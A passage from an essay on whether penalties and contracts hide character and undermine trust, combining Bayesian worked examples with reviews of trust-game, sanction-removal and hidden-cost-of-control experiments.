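Suppose that 50 of 100 partners are trustworthy, the other 50 are opportunists, and each makes a promise. With no penalty for breaking it, all the trustworthy partners and 10 of the opportunists keep their promises, so a partner who has kept his promise is trustworthy with a probability of 50/60, or 0.83. With a penalty, 45 of the opportunists keep their promises, and the probability is only 50/95, or 0.53. The trustor began at 0.50, so she learns very little from a promise kept under a penalty.

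Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general result. If p is the probability that a partner is trustworthy before he keeps a promise, and q is the rate at which opportunists keep faith, the probability afterwards is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The table applies this formula repeatedly, starting from 0.50.

| Promises kept in a row | q = 0.20 | q = 0.50 | q = 0.90 | q = 1 |
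|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

When q is 0.90, the trustor needs about fifteen kept promises to learn as much as from one kept without a penalty. The trustor learns nothing only in the last column, where no opportunist ever breaks a promise. The argument from evidence relies on the assumption that every effective penalty deters opportunists this completely.

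The figures rest on the assumption that an opportunist decides afresh each time. One who is waiting for a larger gain may keep every small promise until then, and his record will then be misleading with or without a penalty. The wish to be invited back can make him keep his promises just as a deposit can. If a penalty made trust impossible by hiding character, any friendship that both people wanted to keep would also make it impossible.

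The trustor learns about her partners faster without a penalty, but she also earns less. In the example, 40 partners in 100 cheat her without a penalty and 5 with one. In the trust game, she gains 10 if her partner returns the money and loses 10 if he keeps it, so she makes an average of 2 a game without the penalty and 9 with it, a difference of 7.

A penalty also makes a breach harder to interpret. Suppose half of all partners are trustworthy and fail 5 per cent of the time by accident, while the other half are opportunists who deliberately breach 80 per cent of the time without a penalty and 10 per cent with one. After a breach with no penalty, the probability that the partner is trustworthy is 5/85, or 0.06. With the penalty it is 5/15, or 0.33, because the penalty prevents most deliberate breaches but no accidents. An owner who holds a large deposit and finds a vase missing should therefore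 be slower to conclude that her sitter is a thief than an owner who holds none.

### Bellia's reply

The legal scholar Anthony Bellia argued in 2002 that enforcing a promise doesn't necessarily diminish the relationship of trust in which it is made. In his view, making and performing enforceable promises can help people build such relationships and pursue many other goods. One way to defend this view is to point out that strangers often won't deal with each other at all without a contract, and then neither learns anything about the other. Kimel's argument leaves out this case, because it compares a promise kept under a contract with the same promise kept freely.

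The Bayesian example supports Bellia if the trustor is more pessimistic and thinks that only 30 per cent of partners are trustworthy. Without a penalty, the chance that a partner keeps faith is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, which is less than the one half she needs in the trust game, so she keeps her money. With the penalty, the chance is 0.93 and she sends it. If he keeps faith four times, the probability that he is trustworthy rises only from 0.30 to 0.40, but this raises the chance that he would keep faith without a penalty to 0.52. She can then drop the penalty and begin to learn more quickly.

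Markovits (2004), in *Contract and Collaboration*, supports Bellia with a different argument. He observes that promises and contracts establish relations among the people who make them, including many of our most important relationships, such as marriage and employment. People who sign a contract then usually have to spend time together and solve problems they didn't foresee. An employer may learn a good deal about a new employee from how he behaves when a customer shouts at him, even if she learns nothing from his coming to work on the days his contract requires.

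Bellia's reply doesn't show that contracts always help. Two people who would have dealt with each other anyway may learn less about each other if they sign one. The effect of a contract depends on whether they would otherwise have relied on a bare promise or not dealt with each other at all.

### What a penalty leaves visible

A penalty hides a person's motives only for the conduct it covers. The deposit gives the sitter a reason to leave the furniture alone, but not to spend his Saturday waiting for the neighbour's plumber. Suppose 60 per cent of trustworthy sitters would wait for the plumber, but only 10 per cent of opportunists would. If the owner has already raised her estimate of the probability that he is trustworthy to 0.53 because the furniture is safe, hearing from the neighbour that he waited should raise it to 0.87.

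Detailed contracts can remove this kind of evidence by leaving less room to do more than the terms require. In *doing away with lawyers*, Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School, who thinks strict, extremely detailed contracts take away managers' ability "to go out of their way to cooperate". For example, a sitter whose contract lists every duty may never get a chance to show that he would have done most of them unasked.

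Conduct that nobody is likely to detect is also informative, but the trustor seldom sees it and usually has to rely on the trustee to tell her. If the sitter finds a $50 note behind the washing machine and leaves it on the table, the owner learns that he gave up money she would never have missed. An opportunist who wanted to seem honest might do the same, but it would cost him $50. The owner could also hide the note there on purpose, but the sitter must not realise that it is a test. That condition is also hard to meet with machines that recognise tests.

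A trustor can sometimes learn more from a trustee's acceptance of a penalty than from his good conduct under it. Suppose all trustworthy sitters agree to leave a deposit with the owner, but only 40 per cent of opportunists do, because the rest look for such jobs in order to steal. The sitter's agreement raises the probability that he is trustworthy from 0.50 to 0.71. If he then keeps faith under the penalty, it rises only to 0.74.

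Willingness to post a bond is evidence of good character only if opportunists would refuse to post one. In Raub's model, even a self-interested trustee pledges a bond large enough to deter him from abusing trust. His pledge is good evidence that he will keep faith, but not that he has a good character. A trustworthy but cautious house-sitter might refuse to pay a deposit because he would lose it if a burglar broke in. And if an agency requires a deposit from every sitter, a homeowner learns little from a particular sitter's payment.

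Groups can give a similar signal by voting for penalties that will apply to their own members. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which such votes showed people that others were inclined to cooperate.

A penalty also hides competence much less than it hides good intentions. Fear of the medical board can make a careless surgeon try harder, but it can't give an unskilled surgeon the skill she lacks. A patient may therefore reasonably trust a surgeon's skill because of her record, even if the surgeon always operated under the threat of losing her licence.

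### Trust and assurance

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi introduced the distinction between trust and assurance. Both are expectations that someone will cooperate, but trust is based on what he is like, including his attitude towards you, while assurance is based only on his incentives.

In the Bayesian example, the probability that a partner is trustworthy is 0.50 before any dealings, with or without a penalty. The probability that he will keep a promise is 0.60 without a penalty and 0.95 with one. The penalty therefore greatly increases assurance from the start but doesn't increase trust. If he then keeps one promise under the penalty, the probability that he is trustworthy rises only to 0.53. If the penalty is then removed, the probability that he will keep his next promise falls to 0.62. It would have been 0.87 if he had kept the first promise without a penalty.

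An owner who looks only at how safe she feels could miss this. After feeling safe for ten summers, she may easily think she knows what the sitter is like.

*Trust Building via Risk Taking*, by Cook, Yamagishi and colleagues, describes how strangers come to trust each other. It defines trust building as a process in which risky dealings become relations where people trust each other and honour that trust. According to the paper, trusting always involves some risk where nobody monitors or punishes opportunists. On this account, assurance can get in the way of trust because people who have removed the risk have fewer occasions to show each other what they are like. That doesn't mean they must remove every penalty. In the example, a trustor still runs some risk when opportunists keep faith 90 per cent of the time, and still has something to learn.

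Two people can have both trust and assurance. If the owner knew the sitter well before he left a deposit, she may put the probability that he is honest at 0.95. A kept promise will hardly change her estimate, but the deposit gives her no reason to lower it. To that extent, a penalty interferes more with building trust than with trust that already exists.

### After a contract disappears

Malhotra and his colleague Keith Murnighan tested whether contracts prevent people from learning to trust each other. In their 2002 experiment, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, the first player had $8. She could keep it, leaving the second player with nothing, or hand it over, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and leave her with $4. Handing over the money would therefore gain or lose her $4, so under Coleman's rule she would do it only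 if she thought he was more likely than not to split the money.

Participants made this decision in four rounds. The researchers told some of them that the second player had chosen a binding contract. After two rounds, they told these participants that he had now rejected the contract. The others played all four rounds without contracts.

| | With the contract or at the start | In the third round |
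|---|---|---|
| Contract for two rounds, then none | 100% chose to trust | about 40% |
| No contract in any round | about 86% | no similar decline |

Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that the contracts had kept people from seeing each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. That probably explains part of the result, but doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the Bayesian example, the trustor learns a little from two promises kept under a penalty, so once the penalty is removed, she should trust roughly as much as she would have at the start without one. But in the experiment, people who had lost a contract trusted less than half as often as people who started without one.

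The second player's refusal probably explains the difference. He had apparently used a contract twice and then turned one down, so the first player could easily suspect that he planned to keep the money. Most owners would worry about a sitter who left a deposit for two summers and refused in the third. The experiment would be better evidence for Kimel if a third party had abolished the contract for everybody.

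Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding contracts as a remedy. Two firms can agree on what each expects of the other without making the agreement enforceable, so each can still take the other's performance as a sign of goodwill. They retain one of the main benefits of a contract, knowing what counts as keeping it. But a non-binding contract gives no protection against a partner who signs in bad faith.

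### Taking sanctions away from a group

Other researchers have removed sanctions without letting the trustee refuse them. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Daele and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments on social dilemmas, in which each member of a group does better by not contributing but everyone does better if all contribute. Some participants made one decision under a sanction for failing to contribute and another after the experimenters had removed it. They trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had never faced a sanction. The sanction also reduced cooperation when people had trusted one another at the beginning, which suggests that it did more harm to groups with good relations.

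The usual explanation draws on psychologists' discounting principle, which says that when people see a sufficient cause for some behaviour, they give less weight to other possible causes. A participant who sees the others contribute under a threat attributes their contributions to the threat and expects them to stop once it is removed. This is a rougher form of the Bayesian reasoning, and people may take it too far by treating a 90 per cent penalty as if it fully explained the contributions.

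In an earlier paper, *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005), Mulder and several of the same colleagues reported that people were more pessimistic about their group's chances of full cooperation when a sanctioning system was in place. People strongly supported an existing sanction whatever feedback they received. The researchers suggested that a sanctioning system may create the need for itself, which can make it hard to remove.

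Later experiments have partly confirmed these findings. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) ran two laboratory experiments in which groups used rewards and punishments to get people to cooperate. Cooperation fell after the experimenters removed the rewards and punishments, and the change in people's trust in one another helped explain the fall. A moral appeal produced as much cooperation as the sanctions, and its effect was more likely to last.

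In *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) looked for the same fall with punishment alone, and registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance. They put 200 Japanese students into groups of four. In each round, each student received 20 points and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters then doubled the total and shared it equally. In half the groups, anyone who gave less than 10 points lost 12. After five rounds the experimenters removed this fine, and the groups played five more.

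| Average contribution out of 20 | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Groups fined in the first five rounds | 14.12 | 7.67 |
| Groups never fined | 8.51 | 5.72 |

Contributions dropped sharply when the fine was removed, but not below those of groups that had never faced one. They were higher over the last five rounds, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, which began with five rounds without a fine, Mizuno and Shimizu also found no lasting harm to cooperation.

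A fall in contributions after a fine ends does not by itself show that the fine did lasting harm, because people who contributed only to avoid it will stop. Evidence of lasting harm would be that people who had faced the fine ended up contributing less than people who never had.

Members of the groups without a fine saw contributions decline from round to round. With no fine to explain good or bad behaviour, they may have reached the discouraging but reasonable conclusion that many of the others were selfish. A penalty that obscures people's motives hides bad ones as well as good ones, so Kimel's argument is most worrying when people are better than the penalty allows them to show.

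The fined groups may also have had better evidence than the discounting principle suggests. A student who cared only about points would have given 10, the least that avoided the fine, but the average was above 14. The fine couldn't account for the extra 4 points, so the others could take them as a sign of willingness to cooperate. Mizuno and Shimizu didn't test this explanation. They thought other influences might have offset the harm, such as a norm of contributing that the fine had strengthened. They also pointed out that their unfined groups contributed less than the comparable groups in the experiment by Chen, Pillutla and Yao, which may have made a harmful effect harder to detect. Their main test compared contributions, so people might still have trusted one another less without contributing less.

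Posten and colleagues found that people's expectations after a sanction are easy to change. In four main experiments and a smaller additional one, with 2,823 participants in all, people first decided how much to contribute under a sanction and usually then decided again without it. Contributions fell, but they were on average 25 per cent higher when the authority said it was removing the sanction because it trusted people to contribute than when it gave no reason. Participants received no feedback on payoffs until the end, so they had hardly any new evidence about one another. A sanction therefore seems more likely to leave people unsure about others, and willing to take the authority's word, than firmly convinced that others are selfish.

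### Negotiated and reciprocal exchange

Another way to test the argument is to compare people who never face a risk of betrayal with people who do. In *Risk and trust in social exchange* (2000), Molm, Takahashi and Peterson compared two forms of exchange in the laboratory. In negotiated exchange, partners bargained over terms and made binding agreements. In reciprocal exchange, each person gave something to the other without any agreement and had to wait to see whether the other would give anything in return.

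Reciprocal exchange produced stronger trust and stronger feelings of commitment. Signs that a partner was trustworthy had a greater effect on trust in reciprocal exchange. The second finding matters more here because it is what the Bayesian example would lead us to expect, since the same good behaviour is stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the partner was free to behave badly.

But the two forms of exchange also differ in other ways. Bargaining over every deal reminds people that their interests conflict, while exchanging favours need not. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the haggling rather than the lack of risk. Neighbours who take turns driving each other's children to school might trust each other less if they had to negotiate the petrol money every morning, even without a contract.

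Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* lists the work of Molm, Malhotra and Mulder among studies showing that enforcement can undermine people's own motivation to cooperate. But a deposit may hide a sitter's goodwill from the owner without weakening it. If she then removes the deposit, she can find out that he was honest all along, whereas if the deposit has weakened his goodwill, she may find that he isn't. Most of the results above concern what people believed about one another, not how fines affect the trustee's own conduct.

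### What executives expected

Bohnet and Baytelman (2007), in *Institutions and Trust*, tried to separate people's expectations from their willingness to take a risk. They asked 353 senior executives what they would do in five versions of the trust game, with an imaginary $100 at stake. In the first version, anonymous strangers met once. Each of the others added either a conversation before the decision, a conversation afterwards, a chance to punish, or repetition for five rounds. In the punishment version, the trustor could halve the trustee's holdings at no cost to herself after seeing how much he had returned.

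In the anonymous version, trustors were willing to send $55 on average and expected $70 back. Trustees were willing to return $61. All four additions made trustors expect and send more, and trustees planned to return more.

Each trustor also decided how much of $100 to give to a stranger who could return nothing, knowing that the experimenters would triple the gift. They gave $25 on average. In the anonymous trust game, people who gave more to the stranger also sent more to the trustee. This connection disappeared when punishment was available, because selfish trustors sent more and generous ones sent less. Bohnet and Baytelman concluded that all four additions had crowded out what they call intrinsic trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable whether or not one expects a return.

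On Hardin's account, it is odd to call this trust, since giving money to someone who can't return it is just generosity. But the result suggests that Kimel was right to extend the veil to the trustor. A large sum gives the trustee in the anonymous game some evidence that the sender is generous, but if she can punish him, it is almost no evidence of her generosity.

Trustees seemed less affected. In every version, they planned to return between 1.37 and 1.47 times what they expected to receive, and once Bohnet and Baytelman accounted for these expectations, the additions had no separate effect on trustworthiness. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and participants could not observe their partners and revise their opinions of them. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that penalties immediately raise expectations than that they slow later learning.

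### Slower learning, or no trust at all

The argument from evidence could support either of two conclusions, the weaker being that penalties slow down learning about character. The arithmetic shows why they should, and Molm and colleagues' finding that signs of trustworthiness count for less in negotiated exchange supports this fairly directly. The removal experiments also support it for trust, although the results for cooperation are mixed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from strangers in short games, who can't see whether a partner does favours such as waiting for the neighbour's plumber. People outside the laboratory have more evidence about each other, so penalties may well slow their learning less.

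Penalties would make trust impossible only if every opportunist behaved reliably under them and the trustor had no other evidence about the trustee. Some contracts may come close to meeting these conditions within a narrow matter. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) accept that a perfectly enforceable contract leaves no role for trust, but argue that trust and enforcement can otherwise be complements. In their experiment with principals and agents, stronger enforcement produced large gains from trade when people began with high trust, and higher trust helped much more when the means of enforcement were good. This counts against the idea that people have to choose between enforcement and trust. It doesn't show that contracts reveal character, because trust in the experiment means an optimistic belief at the start.

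Studies of companies give more favourable results for contracts than laboratory experiments do, but they are harder to interpret. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers and found that contracts can form a basis for trust, according to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. One reason may be that a contract clarifies what each side has to do, so neither mistakes a misunderstanding for bad faith. Another may be that firms that already trust each other are more willing to spend months writing a contract together. Imbert concludes in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* that the effects of contracts on trust remain uncertain. He notes that earlier researchers asked only whether a contract existed, while recent researchers look at what it contains.

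The size of the penalty matters in the Bayesian example too. A trustor who thinks that 30 per cent of partners are trustworthy needs some penalty before she will deal with them, but it may not need to be large. If a smaller penalty makes opportunists keep their promises half the time, the chance that a partner will keep a promise is 0.65, which is high enough for her to go ahead. One kept promise then raises the probability that he is trustworthy to 0.46, and she can drop the penalty. Under the larger penalty, she had to wait for four kept promises. But the smaller penalty leaves her with a 35 per cent chance of being cheated the first time, compared with 7 per cent under the larger one, so she might sensibly prefer it when a camera is at stake but not when a painting is.

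## Experiments on trust games with fines

A penalty might make trustworthy people less willing to keep faith. Economists say that a penalty or reward crowds out a person's own motive to cooperate when it weakens that motive. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect, because it assumes that trustworthy partners keep faith every time, with or without a penalty. An owner who chooses a small penalty over a large one also assumes that the small one does no harm. But if a deposit makes a kind sitter less kind, she could lose more from his reduced goodwill than she gains from deterrence. Economists have tested for crowding out by adding a fine to the trust game.

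### Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) recruited 238 students in a lunch room at the University of Bonn for *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*. The students played the usual trust game with 10 units of money each, except that the first player, the investor, also wrote down how much she wanted back. In 24 pairs, that was the only change. In another 45 pairs, she could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units if he returned less than she had asked for. The trustee saw whether she had threatened the fine before he made his own decision. If he had to pay it, she didn't receive the money.

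The results were quite different from what we would expect if everyone were selfish. A selfish trustee would return up to 4 to avoid the fine, and otherwise nothing, so the threat could only help.

| | No fine available (24 pairs) | Fine threatened (30 pairs) | Fine waived (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
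| Investor's final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

On average, investors who threatened the fine finished with less than the 10 they started with, so they would have done better to send nothing. Ten of the 30 trustees who faced the threat returned nothing, while all 15 whose investors had waived the fine returned something.

The effect depended on how much the investor asked for. If a trustee returns two thirds of the tripled amount, the two players finish with equal payoffs. When investors asked for more than this, trustees returned 22% under the threat of a fine and 60.1% when the investor had waived it. When investors asked for two thirds or less, trustees returned 35.2% and 43% respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that people react badly to a sanction when someone uses it to get more than a fair share.

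In a second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors two scatter plots of how the earlier trustees had responded, one with the threat of a fine and one without. Thirty-four still chose to threaten the fine, about the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach inferred that these investors wanted cheats to be punished even if it cost the investors money, and hadn't simply misjudged the threat's effect. Some investors may also have misread the scatter plots.

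Investors chose whether to threaten the fine, which would normally make the comparison unreliable. This is less of a problem here because the trustee knew only how much his investor had sent, how much she wanted back and whether she had threatened him. Fehr and Rockenbach held the first two constant in a regression, and the threat still lowered returns by 4.56. But only 15 investors waived the fine, and the 60.1% figure comes from those who also made high demands, so it rests on very few people.

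A more serious limit is that Fehr and Rockenbach's significance tests compare trustees who faced the threat of a fine with trustees whose investors had waived it. Some of the difference between these groups could come from gratitude for the waiver rather than resentment of the threat. Testing whether the fine itself does harm requires comparing threatened trustees with those who played when no fine was available. Threatened trustees returned less (30.3% compared with 40.6%), but Fehr and Rockenbach report no test of that difference.

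The fine was also far too small to make a selfish trustee return 20 out of 30. Against such a trustee, the investor could finish with at most 12, for example by sending 2 and asking for 4 back. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a $5 deposit on a houseful of furniture than about a deposit large enough to deter a thief. The players were also strangers who met only once, so a trustee who resented the threat had no relationship to protect.

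### How a small fine can backfire

In the earlier example, the trustee returned the money if his concern for the first player and his bond were together worth at least 20 to him. To add crowding out, suppose that facing any fine, however small, reduces his concern by 8.

| His concern before any fine | No fine | Fine of 4 | Fine of 12 | Fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Returns it |
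| 22 | Returns it | Keeps the money | Returns it | Returns it |
| 30 | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it |

The second player returns the money when there is no fine because his concern is 22. A fine of 4 reduces his concern to 14 and adds 4, for a total of 18, so he keeps the money. A fine of 12 raises the total to 26, so he returns it. His concern has still fallen to 14, but the first player can't see this because she gets her money back. Crowding out can therefore happen even when a fine increases cooperation. An experiment that measures only the money returned shows the net effect of deterrence and lost concern.

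The trustee's concern could fall for several reasons. He might resent the first player for threatening him. He might also start to think about the decision differently. The psychologists Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that sanctions make people more likely to treat a choice as a business matter than as an ethical one. Others have suggested that people discount their own good motives when they are offered money to act well, much as they discount other people's. Of these explanations, only resentment requires him to believe that the first player chose to threaten him.

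### Threats made by lot

Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *When Punishment Fails*, tested whether it matters who makes the threat. In 149 pairs at George Mason University, the investor decided whether to threaten a $4 fine, as in Bonn. In another 117 pairs, the experimenters drew envelopes from a box in front of the trustees to determine which half would face the fine. The investors in these pairs didn't learn about the fines until the trustees had decided, and the trustees knew this, so a trustee who faced the fine couldn't reasonably take it as a sign of his investor's distrust.

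Houser and colleagues focused on investors who asked for no more than an equal split. They called a threat severe if the investor wanted less than $8 back and weak otherwise. They combined the results from both methods because they were so similar.

| What the trustee did | No threat | Threat of a $4 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for less than $8: returned at least that much | 23% | 69% |
| Asked for less than $8: returned nothing | 19% | 22% |
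| Asked for $8 or more: returned at least that much | 25% | 30% |
| Asked for $8 or more: returned nothing | 25% | 46% |

The severe threat tripled the share of trustees who did what the investor asked, and the weak threat nearly doubled the share who returned nothing. Under weak threats, 43% of trustees returned nothing when the threat came from the investor and 50% when it came from the draw. Under severe threats, 72% complied when the threat came from the investor and 65% when it came from the draw. Neither difference was statistically significant, so resentment of the investor doesn't seem to explain why weak threats fail.

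Houser and colleagues think the threat shifted trustees' attention from what was decent to what was profitable. In questionnaires after the experiment, trustees who had faced no threat often wrote that they returned money to avoid feeling guilty. Those who had faced a threat were much more likely to mention their earnings. This evidence is modest because the questionnaires were voluntary and the researchers examined them only casually.

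The fine may also have discouraged trustees from returning part of what the investor wanted. Without a threat, more than half of them returned something but less than she had asked for. Only 8% did so under a severe threat, and about a quarter under a weak one. Suppose the investor asks for $12 and the trustee would have returned $6. He will now be fined $4 whether he returns $6 or nothing, and avoiding the fine would take another $6. He may decide that the fine pays for his breach and return nothing.

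According to Houser and colleagues, about 20% of trustees will return nothing and another 20% will return everything the investor asks for, whether or not they face a fine. The other 60% respond in opposite ways to weak and severe threats. An owner who doesn't know which kind of sitter she has would therefore take a risk by asking for a small deposit. But the experiment doesn't show whether a large deposit would protect a valuable painting, because the fine was always $4 and so was severe only when the investor had asked for a small amount. Even then, it wasn't always enough to deter a selfish trustee, who would rather lose $4 than return $7.

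Houser and colleagues suggest that weak fines are common, even if they backfire, because they are cheap and let officials look as if they are doing something. Severe fines for small offences are hard to believe in and expensive to enforce. It is also difficult to know what people would have done without the fine. One of their examples is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasters. In 2000 it imposed seven fines for indecent programming, totalling $48,000, which a broadcaster could easily treat as a cost of doing business.

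### Late parents and big sticks

The best-known case of a fine that backfired comes from nurseries. In *Carry a big stick, or no stick at all*, Calabuig, Fatas and colleagues describe a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents tended to collect their children even later after nurseries introduced a fine for lateness. Calabuig and colleagues think the parents probably saw the fine as too low. The title of Gneezy and Rustichini's paper, *A Fine Is a Price*, suggests how this could happen. A parent who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting can now think of the fine as payment for her time. If the guilt bothered him more than the fine does, he has less reason to arrive on time.

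The finding on late parents resembles the result of the draw in Houser's experiment, because a fine on every late parent doesn't signal suspicion of any particular parent. It also suggests that crowding out can occur between people who meet repeatedly, not only between strangers who meet once, since parents and teachers see each other every day.

Calabuig and colleagues tested whether giving investors greater power to punish works better. They gave each of 96 students in Valencia either 10 or 40 units at the start of a trust game. In some rounds, the investor could punish the trustee after seeing how much he had returned, paying 1 unit for every 3 she took from him. Investors could therefore punish severely when they had 40 units and the trustee had 10, but only slightly when the amounts were reversed. They didn't announce penalties in advance, so trustees had to guess whether they would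 be punished.

When the investor was richer than the trustee, the option to punish raised the amount she sent from 11.2% of her money to 19.9%. It didn't raise the average amount sent in any other pairing. Trustees responded in nearly the opposite way. They generally returned a larger share when the investor could punish them, except when she was the richer player. In that case they returned 66% of what she had sent without punishment and 71% with it, and the difference wasn't significant. (These are shares of the amount before the experimenters tripled it.)

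So the power to punish heavily made investors more confident, but gave them little reason to be. Calabuig and colleagues suggest that when an investor who can easily punish sends a generous sum, the trustee attributes it to her power rather than her trust. This is a guess, but it fits Bohnet and Baytelman's finding that generous people no longer send more than others when they can punish. This explanation also makes the Valencia results hard to reconcile with a simple rule that strong penalties work and weak ones backfire.

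### Waiving the fine

The Bonn experiment did not establish whether threatening a fine did harm or waiving it did good. Fehr and List (2002), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran the same game with 126 Costa Rican students and 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills. Each unit was worth 20 cents to the students and $2 to the executives, who had higher incomes. Everyone played twice, each time with a different partner. In one game no fine was available, and in the other the investor could threaten a fine of 4 units.

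| Share of the tripled amount returned | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 44.1% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Students | 31.6% | 34.9% | 52.9% |

The executives returned significantly less under the threat of a fine than when no fine was available, a comparison Fehr and Rockenbach didn't test. Greedy demands can't easily explain the result, because executives asked for roughly an equal split on average whether or not they threatened the fine. The students, however, returned about as much under the threat as without it, so Fehr and List found crowding out in only one of their two groups.

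Both groups returned the most when the investor could have threatened the fine and chose not to. The trustee then has the same financial incentives as when no fine exists, but Fehr and List think he sees the waiver as an act of trust and responds by being more trustworthy. Suppose a house-sitting agency's standard contract includes a $500 deposit, and the owner crosses it out in front of the sitter. If Fehr and List are right, the sitter may take better care of the house than if the contract had never mentioned a deposit. Having a sanction available would then help the owner show trust, provided she didn't use it.

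Most investors who could threaten the fine still did so, including 23 of the 38 executives and 50 of the 63 students. Fehr and List suggest that these investors may have wanted to punish trustees who let them down, or may have overestimated how much other people care about money.

Later studies make the benefit of waiving a fine look less certain. In Houser's experiment, trustees whose investors had chosen not to threaten them behaved much like trustees whom the draw had spared the threat. Wuthisatian, Pingle and Nichols (2017), in *To support trust and trustworthiness*, repeated Fehr and List's game with 37 pairs in Nevada. Trustees returned about the same amount on average whether the investor waived the fine (7.3) or threatened it (7.0). Investors who threatened the fine had sent less, so their trustees returned more for each unit sent, 1.5 compared with 1.1 when the investor waived it.

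Wuthisatian and colleagues also let some investors send a written message. Trustees returned an average of 11.4 when investors sent a message without threatening the fine, and 6.7 when they sent a message and threatened it. The researchers concluded that the threat had cancelled the benefit of the message. But only seven investors sent a message without the threat, and they also sent more money. For each unit sent, trustees returned 1.3 without the threat and 1.1 with it, so much of the difference may come from the larger sums.

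### Fines within and between ethnic groups

Levely and Bartos (2018), in *Sanctioning and Trustworthiness Across Ethnic Groups*, ran the game on the outskirts of Mazar-e-Sharif in Afghanistan. They recruited 434 married men from two ethnic groups, Tajiks and Hazaras, who mostly live in separate neighbourhoods. Each player received 100 afghanis, about $2, and the fine was 40 afghanis. Some men played with a partner from their own group and others with a partner from the other.

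The experiment avoids the problem of investors choosing their own condition. Each trustee responded to several combinations of an amount sent, an amount requested and a decision about the fine. He knew that one combination came from his real partner, but not which one. Levely and Bartos measured the effect of the fine using only the other combinations, which were assigned at random.

With no fine available, trustees returned 58.4% of the tripled amount to investors from their own group and 42.3% to investors from the other group. The threat of a fine raised the share only slightly within groups, to about 62%, and the effect was not significant in a regression. Between groups, it raised the share to 58.5%, almost closing the gap. When an investor had waived the fine, returns between groups were 49.3%, higher than with no fine available but lower than under the threat, while the waiver made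 no difference within groups.

The fine could have had no effect within groups, or it could have deterred some trustees and weakened the goodwill of others. To separate these possibilities, Levely and Bartos looked at trustees who returned more than the investor had asked for. These trustees had nothing to fear from the fine, so if they returned less once it applied, their attitude must have changed. Within groups, the share of decisions in which trustees returned more than requested fell from about 33% to 23%. Between groups, it rose from 15% to 22%. Neither change was significant at the 5% level, though the fall within groups came close. The results suggest that the fine crowded out some goodwill within groups, but that deterrence offset this.

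It is not obvious why people would react differently to their own group. The men had lived with very little formal enforcement, and fewer than 6% of them had ever signed a written contract. About 19% owed informal loans to members of their own group, but fewer than 1% owed money to anyone in the other. They were used to relying on their own group without penalties, so a fine may have seemed out of place within it. Between groups, where people were less used to relying on one another, a fine may have clarified what each side expected.

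Levely and Bartos also cite an experiment by Riener and Wiederhold, who found that control reduced effort more among pairs who had first done a team-building exercise together. Mulder and colleagues found a similar effect in groups whose members had trusted one another at the start. Penalties may therefore do the most harm among people who already trust each other and have little need for them. For example, an owner would have more to lose by asking a friend for a deposit than by asking a stranger.

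### Control without a fine

A trustor can also limit what the trustee is able to do instead of penalising him. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this in a game between a principal (the trustor) and an agent (the trustee). In one version, the agent has 120 units and decides how many to give up, and the principal receives 2 for each. Before he decides, she can require him to give up at least 10. A selfish agent would give up 10 if she did this and nothing if she didn't, so against such an agent she should always impose the minimum.

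Falk and Kosfeld found that most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. If an agent would have given up 30 units freely but gives up only 15 under the requirement, the principal receives 30 instead of 60. They call this loss a hidden cost of control. The requirement isn't a sanction, because the agent cannot breach it. But it closes off part of his choice, as sanctions do according to the puzzle's second claim.

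Other researchers have only partly reproduced the result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and found hidden costs, but titled their paper, also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*, with the subtitle *An Unsuccessful Replication Study*. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, extended this work to four repetitions with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found that they were usually too small to significantly undermine the incentives. In terms of the earlier example, control reduced people's concern, but usually by no more than it increased their compliance.

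Across these experiments, a penalty seems most likely to backfire when it is small compared with what the trustee can gain, when the trustor uses it to demand more than a fair share, or when there is already a lot of goodwill to lose. The last condition would help explain why the threat reduced returns among the Costa Rican executives, who returned 44.1% without it, but not among the students, who returned only 31.6%. It doesn't explain why the threat made the Afghan trustees return more, since they returned 42.3% to the other ethnic group without a fine, nearly as much as the executives.

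### What returned money shows about trust

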